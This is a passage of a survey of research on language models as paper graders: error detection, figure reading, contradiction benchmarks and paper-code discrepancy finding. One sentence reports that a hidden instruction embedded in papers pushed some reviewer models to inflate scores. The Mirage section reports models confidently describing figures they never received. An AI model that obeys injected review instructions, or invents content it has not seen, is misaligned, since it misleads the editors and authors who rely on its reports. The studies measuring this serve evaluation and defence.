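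The filtering also makes these rates lower than they would be on a random set of errors. GPT-5 found 31% of the errors it had written and then missed during filtering. Some of this is due to looser scoring in the final test, but it also suggests that one failed attempt doesn't prove a model can't find an error. Litvak's repeated runs suggest otherwise, so it's unclear how much a second attempt helps.

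The models in *FLAWS* received PDFs, as did Teo and colleagues' own system, so neither test isolates text-only grading. But the planted errors were in the wording, equations and tables, so the models didn't need to interpret a chart to find them.

### Looking for errors while writing a review

Xi and colleagues asked directly for errors because Liu and Shah had found that GPT-4 did better when asked for errors than when asked for a review. A reviewer has to consider novelty, clarity and much else, and may never check whether the conclusions follow from the results.

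Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether automatic reviewers notice faulty reasoning in 133 AI papers converted to text. They used GPT-4o-mini to insert the errors. Some edits turned correlations into causes or dropped the conditions on a finding, others added conclusions that the experiments didn't support, and others weakened a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion, for example by changing a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. For comparison, they also made harmless changes, such as switching from American to British spelling.

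They then compared the reviews of the altered and original papers on the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive comments and the overall score. None of the 12 automatic reviewers reacted significantly more to broken reasoning than to harmless changes. The reviewers included versions based on GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4, which are all old models now.

Dycke and Gurevych simulated an ideal reviewer to check that their measures could detect a reaction to a flaw. They took an existing review, paraphrased it, added a comment on the flaw and lowered the score. This reviewer showed a significant effect, but its reviews stayed almost the same apart from the added criticism. Real reviews varied a lot more. Even when the changes to a paper were harmless, the reviews from before and after shared only 27% to 57% of their combined points. A real reviewer could therefore have noticed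 some flaws without producing a significant average effect.

A later study, *ProReviewer* (2026), used 115 papers from the same dataset and checked directly whether each review listed the planted flaw in reasoning as a weakness. Detection ranged from 2% for CycleReviewer to 27% for ProReviewer, with AI-Scientist-v2 at 21%. All the systems tested ran on open-weight models, so stronger commercial models may do better.

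### How many reported errors are real?

A grader can raise its detection rate by reporting more problems, so precision matters too. Bianchi and colleagues built a checker that uses GPT-5 in two stages, first to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or calculations, and then to try to remove false alarms. They ran it on 2,500 published papers from two AI conferences and a journal.

The researchers reviewed 316 mistakes that the checker reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263, for a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them overall, with rates ranging from 67% for mistakes in mathematics to 54% for wrong cross-references.

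The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per published paper. If its precision and recall were the same across the whole collection, about 3.9 of those would be real, and a typical paper would contain about 6.5 real mistakes. This estimate is rough because recall was measured on mistakes planted in very few papers.

Most of the mistakes were minor. The checker reported at least one in 99.2% of the papers, so having an error is a very weak indicator of a paper's quality. Severity is more useful but harder to judge. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as potentially substantive and the human reviewers marked 86, but they agreed on only 62.

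Simpler setups can report many more doubtful errors. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three open-weight models read articles from eight journals and reported "clear errors" in most of them. GPT-OSS 120B reported such errors in more than 90% of the articles in six of the journals. An informal check found that some of the reports were wrong, some identified real but minor errors, and others were plausible.

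### When the text is consistent but the data are not

All these methods depend on a conflict, a noticeable gap or outside knowledge. Suppose a paper gives a model's accuracy as 91.2% in the abstract, the main table and the conclusion, but that accuracy was measured on the data used to tune the model, not on the final test data. The text is consistent and 91.2% is believable, so a text-only grader can't discover the mistake.

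Invented data can pass checks such as GRIM and statcheck. Someone who makes up 20 whole-number answers and calculates the statistics correctly will get a possible mean and a p-value that matches the test statistic. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) notes that neither check was designed for papers in which a language model has generated everything, including the tables.

Misattributed numbers may be more common than fabricated ones, at least in papers by AI research agents. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims from 18 such papers against the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for the reported value would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. A grader therefore needs to know which run produced a number,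 which can't be proved from the paper's text.

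## How well do graders use the figures and tables they are shown?

A grader that sees the figures can look for errors that can't be found in the text alone, but the models tested so far have made little use of the figures. In one large comparison, adding images barely changed the reviews, and in another it reduced the number of errors found. When researchers gave six models full papers in which a figure contradicted the text, the models identified the contradiction in about 4% of reviews, or 20% if the request named the figure. Newer models read images better than most of the models in these studies, so these rates may be out of date.

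### Do images improve a review?

Gao and colleagues tested this by giving models the text-only, text-and-figures and page-image versions of their 240 papers. The 13 tasks included summarizing a paper, listing its weaknesses, scoring it and choosing the better of two papers. The choice between two papers has the clearest right answer, which is the paper that did better at its conference (one accepted for a talk rather than rejected, for example). Guessing would score 50%.

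The largest models averaged 67.9% with text only, 66.0% with text and figures, and 63.9% with page images. The text-only average includes two DeepSeek models that took no images, so comparing only the three models that worked with all three versions is fairer.

| Model | Text only | Text and figures | Page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.5% | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9% | 69.8% | 62.5% |
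| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| Average | 69.1% | 66.0% | 63.9% |

The task had only 96 questions, so the drop from 69.1% to 66.0% comes to three questions per model. That is too few to show that figures do harm, but there is also no sign that they help.

The apparent gain of medium-sized models from figures, from 49.9% to 61.2%, is almost certainly due to a clerical error. The text-only results list the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B as 0.64, apparently a fraction in a column of percentages, and the average counts it as 0.64%. If this is corrected to 64%, the average accuracy of the three medium-sized models that took both kinds of input falls from 64.7% with text only to 61.2% with figures.

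The scoring task gave a similar result. The three large models' scores differed from the human score by an average of 3.3 points out of 10 with text, 3.3 with figures and 3.4 with page images. Their summaries got noticeably worse only with page images, which suggests that these 2025 models lost some content when they read a whole paper as images.

Figures did help some models resist a hidden instruction to write a positive review. The instruction led Qwen2.5-VL-32B to raise its score for 78% of papers when it had only the text, but for 48% when it also had the figures. For GPT-4o, the share hardly changed, from 36% to 34%.

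None of these tasks requires a grader to judge whether a figure supports a claim. A conference's preference for one paper over another probably depends more on novelty and results than on the details of a diagram, so a model could read every figure correctly without scoring any higher.

Planted errors test this more directly. For *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, published in August 2026, Emad Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers. Two older open-weight models reviewed each paper with and without its figures. They were given either an ordinary review prompt or one that told them to check the abstract's numbers against the results and the descriptions of figures against the images.

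| Model | Prompt | Errors found, text only | Errors found, text and figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Ordinary | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Verification | 22% | 16% |
| Pixtral-Large | Ordinary | 18% | 14% |
| Pixtral-Large | Verification | 25% | 25% |

Overall, the verification prompt raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. Figures lowered detection in three of the four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth.

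Pixtral-Large found 36% of the numerical contradictions from the text alone, but only 20% when it also had the figures. The figures may have distracted it. Alharbi certified only nine of the 145 errors as detectable from the image alone, so for most errors the figures added material to process but weren't essential to the check. The audit didn't test what caused the drop.

Neither model reliably checked visual errors against the figures. With the ordinary prompt, both also missed every reversed trend, such as a sentence saying accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Pixtral-Large also proposed the planted errors and judged whether each review had caught them. A human recheck of 63 of its judgments confirmed 92% of them.

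The figures also made the reviews more generous. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave papers 0.5 to 0.9 more points out of 10 when it had them, and Pixtral-Large gave 0.1 to 0.2 more. Gao and colleagues similarly found that models tended to give higher scores to papers with more page images, a pattern that didn't match the human scores. An operator who switches from text to images should therefore not compare the new scores with the old ones.

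### Recognizing a contradiction when told there is one

Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025) built *PRISMM-Bench* from inconsistencies that human reviewers had already pointed out, rather than from planted errors. They started with 18,009 reviews of submissions to the AI conference ICLR in 2024 and 2025. They used only rejected or withdrawn papers whose authors had not replied to the reviews, because authors who reply usually fix such problems.

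A language model flagged 6,056 possible inconsistencies, and human annotators confirmed 384 of them in 353 papers. The most common were contradictions within a figure (23.7%) and between a figure and the text (21.9%). In one paper, for example, a figure and the text define the same reward function differently.

The benchmark turns these cases into multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing scores 25%. There are three tasks:

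- **Identification:** say what the inconsistency is.
- **Remedy:** choose the change that would fix it.
- **Pair match:** given one figure or table, choose the one that conflicts with it. Only 192 cases suit this task.

For the first two tasks, the researchers also varied how much of the paper the model received. The table shows results for the two best of the 21 models they tested and for the best open-weight model.

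| Task | Material supplied | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GLM-4.5V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Conflicting parts only | 63.8% | 65.9% | 51.8% |
| Identification | Full pages | 58.1% | 54.7% | 45.8% |
| Identification | Whole paper | 46.9% | 39.8% | 40.9% |
| Remedy | Conflicting parts only | 54.4% | 61.2% | 43.2% |
| Remedy | Full pages | 51.0% | 51.8% | 35.9% |
| Remedy | Whole paper | 41.1% | 36.7% | 33.1% |
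| Pair match | Conflicting parts only | 70.3% | 66.7% | 52.1% |
| Average | | 53.9% | 52.8% | 42.6% |

The weakest model averaged 27.8%, barely above chance. Accuracy fell as the models received more of the paper, even though the researchers still told them that an inconsistency existed. Small print may explain some of the drop, because the researchers fit a whole paper into five images by arranging its pages in collages three columns wide.

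The wording of the options also affected scores. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right description of the inconsistency 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper. The correct option tended to differ from the others in length or phrasing. Rewriting all the options in a uniform data format cut this rate to 34.0%, and the scores in the table come from that version.

Selch and colleagues measured how much of a score depends on the evidence with a ratio:

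R = (accuracy with evidence − accuracy without evidence) / (1 − accuracy without evidence)

Eight experienced researchers answered a sample of the identification questions with plain-English options. They scored 27.5% without the paper and 77.5% with the conflicting parts, gaining 50 of a possible 72.5 percentage points (R = 69%). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.6% on similar questions, but it had already scored 70.1% without the paper, so it gained only 11.5 of a possible 29.9 points (R = 38%). Judged by final accuracy alone, the model would seem better than the researchers at checking figures. The human sample is small, though, with 40 answers for each amount of context.

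### Finding a contradiction in a full paper

Peer reviewers aren't told in advance that a paper contains an error. In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked six models for ordinary reviews of 31 papers from PRISMM-Bench, without mentioning the known contradiction in each. In one 16-page paper, for example, a caption describes the third of three setups as handling text, but the diagram shows a photograph going into it.

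The researchers collected 1,445 reviews, half of them based on pages with a border drawn around a figure. About 61% of the reviews mentioned the flawed figure, but only 3.3% identified the contradiction. Another 34% mentioned the figure without criticizing it, and 23% raised a concern that the graders did not accept as the documented problem.

The models didn't seem to single out flawed figures. In a comparison covering 25 of the papers, reviews mentioned the flawed figure 58% of the time and the nearest similar figure or table without a known flaw 54% of the time. Putting a border around the flawed figure instead of an unrelated one raised the detection rate by 1.1 percentage points, less than the typical difference between two identical runs.

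In a second run, Zhang and colleagues changed one part of the input at a time. Each row in the table covers 186 reviews of the same 31 papers, except the row on 14 papers, which covers 84 reviews.

| Input | Contradiction identified |
|---|---|
| Full paper with an ordinary review request | 4.3% |
| Same, plus an instruction to check for contradictions | 7.0% |
| Same, plus the name of the flawed figure | 20.4% |
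| Same, plus the figure's name and a question about its consistency | 17.2% |
| A crop of the flawed element placed beside its caption | 3.2% |
| The crop placed elsewhere on the page | 1.6% |
| The crop placed beside the text that states the contradiction | 3.2% |
| The crop paired with the conflicting text (14 papers) | 15.5% |
| Text only, with a placeholder for each figure | 2.2% |
| Text, including words printed inside the figures | 3.2% |
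| Full paper, with the model choosing three figures to check | 4.8% |

Naming the figure, without saying that it contained an error, helped far more than anything else the researchers tried on all 31 papers. The 95% interval was 13.4% to 28.5% when the request named the figure, compared with 1.1% to 8.1% for the ordinary request.

The text-only result combines two groups of papers. In 20 papers, the evidence was only in the drawing, such as the route of an arrow or the height of a bar. Text-only reviews of these papers never identified the contradiction. The rate was 1.7% with page images and 15.8% when the figure was also named. In the other 11 papers, the text also contained the evidence, and the three rates were 6.1%, 9.1% and 28.8%. The models needed the image to find the purely visual contradictions, but usually missed them even with it.

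The instruction to check for contradictions seems to have helped less here than in Alharbi's audit, where a verification prompt nearly doubled detection. The two results may not conflict, because Alharbi's prompt listed specific comparisons to make and models could find many of his planted errors in the text. The rise from 4.3% to 7.0% here is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 9.1, which includes a doubling.

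All these percentages are probably too high. Two language models graded the reviews, and two of the study's authors checked a sample from the first run without seeing the grades. Of the 19 reviews that the models had accepted and the authors could decide on, both confirmed only 10. Nobody checked the second run by hand, so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates.

The answer key also isn't always right. One paper accounts for 10 of the 47 accepted reviews in the first run. Its table counts how often a search procedure selected each set of inputs, while its figure shows how well a system performed after training on each set. The two rankings differ, but they measure different things, so they may not contradict each other.

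The models also differed a great deal:

| Model | Ordinary request | Figure named |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.7% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is based on only 31 reviews. The three OpenAI models ran at low reasoning effort, which may have hurt their performance, since GPT-5 averaged 44.0% on PRISMM-Bench with minimal reasoning and 53.9% with high reasoning. More recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, were used only to grade the reviews.

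### Which step goes wrong?

Suppose a report says that sales rose every quarter, but in one of its 12 charts the bar for the third quarter is shorter than the bar for the second. To catch the error, a grader has to choose to check that chart, read the two bars, connect them to the sentence and recognize the conflict. A failure at any step leads to the same review, which doesn't mention the error.

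Much of the difficulty lies in choosing which figure to check, since naming the figure raised detection almost fivefold. Zhang and colleagues tried to get the same benefit without naming it. They asked each model to list the five figures or tables most central to the paper's claims, then check the top three for consistency. This used about twice as many tokens as an ordinary review, but the detection rate was only 4.8%.

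The main reason is that the flawed figure was among the top three in 34% of runs, and among the top five in 58%. A figure can be central to a paper without being especially likely to contain a mistake. A shortlist of the figures most likely to contain errors might work better, but the study didn't test one.

Checking three figures at once may also have made the models miss contradictions. In the 64 runs where the top three did include the flawed figure, the models identified the contradiction four times. When the researchers gave the same models the same papers and asked about that figure alone, the models identified it 13 times, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. When the researchers named the figure without asking about consistency, the models identified the contradiction 10 times, which isn't clearly different from four.

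An operator could have the grader check every figure in a separate request. This would avoid having to choose which figures to check, but it might produce many false alarms. Naming the flawed figure raised the share of reviews with a concern about it from 20% to 82%, but only 20% identified the known contradiction. Some of the other concerns may have been fair criticism, but if a grader questions nearly every figure it is asked about, a person will have to sort through the results.

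Asking about consistency led to even more claims of contradiction, but no more correct ones. Two separate models read the reviews without the answer key and recorded whether each review claimed that two parts of the paper contradicted each other. The share of reviews that did was 23% with the ordinary request, 44% when the request named the figure, and 54% when it also asked about consistency.

The later steps are harder to separate. Once the models knew which figure to check, the share of their near misses about the wrong element fell from 78% to 56%, while the share about the right element but the wrong problem rose from 10% to 42%. In the photograph example, a model making the second kind of error would criticize the third setup for being unclear without noticing that it receives the wrong kind of input.

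Giving the models a crop of the flawed element and the text it contradicts should remove most of the work of linking the two. In the 14 papers where this was possible, the models diagnosed the flaw correctly in 15.5% of reviews. They did so in 22.6% of reviews of the same papers when told only which figure to check, though the samples are too small to tell which approach works better. The models missed most of the contradictions even with both pieces of evidence, so they must often have misread the element or failed to recognize the conflict.

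The results from *PRISMM-Bench* are much higher, at 64% for GPT-5 when it received only the conflicting parts. But the model only had to recognize the correct diagnosis among four options, while a grader writing a review has to produce it.

### How well do current models read charts and diagrams?

The Claude and Gemini models in ParseBench-2 scored much lower on charts than on tables, but they had to extract the full data behind each chart. A grader often needs less, perhaps only to know which of two bars is taller.

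Simple visual questions are a better guide to that kind of reading. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. Of these, 316 include an image. Some require counting objects, following arrows or reading distorted text, and 28 are about simple charts.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of all the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also wanted to know how often a model would be right every time, so they ran each question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is

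pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. A model that gets five of the six right has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but its pass^4 is only 5/15, or 33%. The questions also come in families of four close variants, and the main score multiplies the four results. A model with five out of six on every variant would score (1/3)⁴, or about 1%.

The table gives this strict score for two groups of questions. The vision group covers colors, counting, text in images, arrows and charts.

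| Model | Mathematics and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.3% | 26.1% |

The choice of model therefore matters a lot for a grader that has to look at figures. GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on these simple images, while a cheap model such as Claude Haiku 5.5 is not.

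Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. A grader has to follow a path to see that a diagram sends a photograph to the wrong place. In 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A reader of the review might not notice such a small mistake, but it could make a correct caption look wrong.

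The 73% figure doesn't predict how often graders will misread ordinary papers. More than half the questions had images, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. In addition, a language model assigned the causes, although a second one produced almost the same share, 72%.

When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on mathematics and symbols rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its vision score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Reasoning helped more on PRISMM-Bench, probably because those questions also require the model to compare pieces of evidence. If a grader has misread a bar or an arrow, further reasoning may build on the mistake.

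Models scored lower on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, screened to remove those a model could answer from the text alone. The best of eight models got 65.6% right, counting a question as right if at least one of three tries succeeded. The gap between this score and those in *Humanity's First Exam* shows how much such results depend on the questions and the models, so neither result can replace a test on the kind of figures a grader will see.

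Even a small error rate matters when a claim depends on a whole curve. If a model reads each point correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it reads all 20 points on a curve correctly is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. A few misread points might make the model misjudge a claim about the curve's exact maximum, even if it could still judge a claim about the overall direction correctly.

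### Describing figures that were never sent

A detailed comment on a figure doesn't prove that the model received the figure. In Alharbi's audit, half the text-only reviews described figures that the models didn't have. The review form had a field for comments on figures and tables, with an instruction to write "not assessable" if the figures were missing.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) studied this behavior more widely. They wrote questions about images in 20 categories and sent them to models without the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details, such as specific license plates and expiration dates, more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions of the kind that evaluators commonly use, most models did this 90% to 100% of the time.

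This means a grader's review may show no sign that an upload failed or a parser dropped the figures. The grader can still praise a clear diagram or complain about an axis label without having seen either. Captions and discussion make this easier because they often describe what the figure is supposed to show. A grader that relies on them will tend to agree with the author's claims instead of checking them against the figure.

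Answering without using the images also inflates scores on image benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. The models' accuracy without the images was, on average, between 70% and 80% of what it was with them.

In a more extreme test, they trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, without seeing the X-rays. The questions evidently contained clues to many of the answers. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read an unfamiliar figure.

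*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes models' tendency to answer without using an image to their training. Standard training data always pair a question with the right image, so a model never practices noticing that an image is missing. Where the text is enough to predict the answer, a model that ignores the image does almost as well in training as one that uses it. In tests across ten domains, 46.1% of the questions were answered correctly without the image by at least one of five commercial models. The benefit of having the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the domain.

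*Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that models have a detectable internal signal when they describe an image they weren't given. The signal could eventually provide a warning, but reading it requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial models generally lack.

Operators can run a simpler check, based on a suggestion by Asadi and colleagues, by sending the same document with and without its figures and comparing the answers. If the comments on the figures hardly change, the model probably didn't base them on the images. One pair of reviews isn't enough, because reviews vary even for the same input. When Zhang and colleagues repeated identical requests, the share of reviews that raised a concern about the flawed figure differed by an average of 11.6 percentage points per paper.

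## Can a model tell whether the code does what the paper says?

Unlike figures, the code behind a paper usually sits in a separate repository, and a reviewer has to read both the paper and the code to know whether they agree. Language models can do part of this work. In the main benchmark, the best models found 46.7% of the known mismatches between real papers and their code, and a more elaborate system has since found about 80% of the same cases. Strong models miss many mismatches, but most of the ones they report are real.

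### What counts as a discrepancy

Baumgärtner and Gurevych define a paper-code discrepancy as a meaningful conflict between the method a paper describes and the one its code implements. The conflict has to change the scientific logic, the experimental protocol or the mathematics. They distinguish three types, shown here with examples from their dataset.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
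| Difference | The code does something other than what the paper describes | The paper defines confidence as the share of a model's sampled answers that are correct. The code records 1 if any answer is correct. |
| Paper omission | The code contains an important step that the paper leaves out | A neural network rescales values between its layers (batch normalization), which the paper never mentions. |
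| Code omission | The paper describes a step that the code lacks | The paper trains a classifier on original and generated images. The code loads only the generated ones. |

The mismatch in the first example can greatly change a result. If one of ten sampled answers is correct, the confidence is 0.1 by the paper's definition but 1 in the code.

The researchers' lead example is subtler. It involves a network whose layers adjust to settings that the user chooses. Two small networks turn the settings into a scale σ and a shift μ, and the layer's output f becomes

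f̃ = σ × f + μ

In the paper, σ and μ can take any value. The code first passes both through a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose f is 2 and the small networks produce a scale of 1.5 and a shift of −0.5. The paper's formula gives 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 2.5. The code converts the scale to 0.82 and the shift to 0.38, so it outputs about 2.0. More importantly, the code's scale can never amplify a value or reverse its sign, and its shift can never lower a value. Other layers may compensate, so the effect on the published results is unknown.

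The sigmoid appears only in the code. Nobody could discover it from the paper alone, because the formula is complete, fits the rest of the text, and describes a network that would work. The dataset labels the case a paper omission because the paper doesn't mention the sigmoid, but "difference" would fit about as well, so the types are not clearly separated.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much accuracy a grader loses without such evidence. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect four kinds of fault in AI-written research, using 200 examples for each kind, half of them faulty. It was right 51.4% of the time from the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the code and experiment logs. The largest gain, from 45.5% to 80.0%, was for data leakage, in which test data influence a model's training.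 The researchers inserted some of the faults by hand. The test also doesn't separate the benefit of the code from that of the logs.

### How many known discrepancies do models find?

*SCICOQA*, first published in January 2026, contains 92 real discrepancies and 543 synthetic ones. The real ones come from people who had tried to use or reproduce the code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 10,636 issues that users had posted on 1,890 GitHub repositories. A small language model shortlisted 232 and the researchers kept 59. They also had GPT-5 extract 132 candidates from 171 published reproduction reports and kept 65.

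GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then checked each case against the paper and the code, and the researchers settled any disagreements. This left 92 discrepancies in 72 papers, mostly about AI. Because two language models vetted the cases, the dataset may lack some that language models find hard to recognize, which would make the detection rates a little too high.

For the synthetic cases, GPT-5 altered the code of 204 projects, half of them outside computer science. Most edits changed only a few lines. In one biology project, the paper describes keeping the parts of a protein within 20 ångströms of any atom of a bound molecule, but the altered code measures the distance from the molecule's center.

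Each of 22 models received a paper's text and code in a single prompt and listed the discrepancies it found. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, checked whether the list included the known discrepancy. The table shows detection rates for eight of the 22 models.

| Model | All real cases (92) | GitHub issues (42) | Reproduction reports (50) | Synthetic cases (543) | Average reports per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
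| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 59.5% | 36.0% | 64.3% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 59.5% | 36.0% | 56.4% | 3.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 47.1% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 4.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% | 54.8% | 26.0% | 48.4% | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 Codex | 27.2% | 31.0% | 24.0% | 48.6% | 2.2 |
| Qwen3 30B Coder | 21.7% | 26.2% | 18.0% | 23.8% | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 3.3% | 7.1% | 0% | 5.2% | 4.2 |

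The top rate of 46.7% is 43 of the 92 real cases. GPT-5's 70.0% on the synthetic cases is less impressive because GPT-5 wrote them. GPT-OSS 20B may also have benefited from judging its own answers. Still, models that did well on synthetic cases generally did well on real ones (a correlation of 0.94), so the synthetic set is useful for ranking models.

Specialized coding models had no advantage. GPT-5 Codex found fewer discrepancies than GPT-5 Mini, partly because it reported fewer than half as many.

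### Most reports are right, but the lists are incomplete

A report that doesn't match a known discrepancy may still be correct. To find out how often, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked by hand 224 such reports from three models on 20 papers. They combined the important discrepancies they confirmed with those already in the dataset, for a total of 129.

| Model | Correct reports | False alarms | Precision | Share of the 129 found |
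|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53 | 3 | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 66 | 9 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72 | 31 | 69.9% | 55.8% |

The pooled list has about 6.5 discrepancies per paper, compared with 1.3 in the original dataset, so users and reproducers had evidently reported only a small share of them. The pooled list is also incomplete, though less so, because it contains only discrepancies that a person or one of the three models noticed. The detection rates in the table leave out any that all of them missed, so the true rates are probably lower.

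GPT-OSS 20B raised most of its false alarms because it misread the code. For example, it sometimes failed to recognize a quantity from the paper because the code used a different variable name. GPT-5's mistakes were more varied and included wrong assumptions about how external libraries behave. A reviewer can usually settle a false alarm by checking the flagged lines, but has no flagged lines to check when the model misses a discrepancy.

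### Why some discrepancies are harder to find

Omissions from the paper are the hardest type of discrepancy to find. Across the real and synthetic cases, GPT-5 found 70.1% of code omissions and 68.0% of differences, but only 51.6% of paper omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 62.7%, 56.4% and 41.9%, respectively.

This is probably because a model can take each step in the paper and look for it in the repository. To find what the paper omits, it has to pick out the code a reader needed to know about from thousands of lines that no paper would describe, such as file handling and progress messages. This difficulty also explains why models did worse on cases from reproduction reports. Half of those are paper omissions, compared with 4 of the 42 from GitHub issues.

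Authors make a similar judgment when they decide what to write down and what code to release. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 recent bioinformatics projects and found that mismatches between paper and code most often came from details the authors apparently considered nonessential. In some projects, the developers had left the corresponding code out of the release.

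Length is another obstacle. The median repository in *SCICOQA* has about 39,000 tokens of code, and 73 of the 276 papers exceed 100,000 tokens once their code is added. GPT-5 found 77.5% of discrepancies when all the relevant files were within the first 32,000 tokens of the prompt, but 50.7% when the last relevant file came after the first 131,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 64.4% to 37.3%. Its context window holds more than a million tokens, so it almost certainly received the relevant files but failed to use them. Large projects may also be harder for other reasons, such as having more ways to carry out the same step.

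Most of the leading models did worst on papers from 2025, which came out after developers had collected most or all of the models' training data. That data may have included some of the older papers and repositories. The lower rate on recent papers is the better guide for peer review, because a new submission can't be in the training data.

Another test suggests that models rely partly on this kind of prior knowledge. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych removed the paper and supplied only the code, the average detection rate of the eight best models fell from 39.9% to 20.8% on real cases and from 52.5% to 36.3% on synthetic ones. The paper clearly helps, but the models still found about half as many real discrepancies without it. This may be because some repositories summarize the method in a readme file, or because a model remembers the published paper.

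### Searching in both directions

If paper omissions are hard to find because models start from the paper, a second search that starts from the code should help. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, built a system that does this, and published their results in September 2026. Dude divides the work among several agents, each a language model with its own task:

1. One agent extracts checkable claims from the paper, covering the algorithm, model, loss function (the quantity that training minimizes), evaluation, data and training. If the paper follows a method from another source, the agent looks that source up.
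2. A second agent searches the repository for each claim and records a full match, a partial match, a mismatch or nothing found.
3. Two further agents review the verdicts. The paper-side agent looks for cases where the code-side agent has read too much into a general statement. It adds detail from the paper, and the code-side agent checks again, for up to two rounds.
4. Another agent starts from the repository and lists important steps that the earlier search didn't cover.
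5. A final checker discards steps that don't matter to this particular paper and looks for the rest in the text. A step that it can't find becomes a paper omission.

The relevance check in step 5 depends on the topic. Code that stores numbers at lower precision to save memory is essential in a paper on model compression but trivial in one about a new classifier.

Liu and colleagues compared Dude with simpler setups on the 92 real cases, using GPT-5.4 throughout.

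| Setup | Discrepancies found | Precision | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% | 0.71 million |
| One agent told to search both ways | 64.1% | 84.3% | 0.75 million |
| Several agents searching both ways | 75.0% | 74.2% | 1.04 million |
| Several agents debating | 59.8% | 93.2% | 1.28 million |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% | 0.76 million |

Dude found 74 of the 92 cases, 20 more than the single agent, and used 7% more tokens. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, detection rose from 52.2% to 75.0% and token use rose by 22%. Averaged over four models, the gain was largest for paper omissions, at 28.5 percentage points, as expected if the search from the code helped.

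Telling one agent to search both ways gave only a quarter of the gain. Dividing the work among several agents improved detection much more but also raised many false alarms. The published precision figures imply 24 false alarms for the plain multi-agent setup and 5 for Dude. Filtering accounted for most of the reduction. Without the filters, Dude would have found one more real case but raised 26 false alarms. Without the exchange between the two reviewing agents, it would have found five fewer real cases and raised 10 false alarms.

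The 80.4% isn't directly comparable with the 46.7% in *SCICOQA*, because Liu and colleagues used newer models and a different judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even their single agent found 58.7%, which is the fair baseline for the 80.4%. Their precision measure also ignores reports that are valid but not in the dataset. Newer models may have seen some of the answers in training, since the real cases come from public web pages and reports.

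A test on 20 newer papers reduces that concern. Dude reported 45 valid discrepancies and 3 invalid ones, the single agent reported 29 and 3, and the plain multi-agent setup reported 46 and 21. Nobody knows how many discrepancies those papers contain, so this test can't give a detection rate.

### Agents that explore the repository

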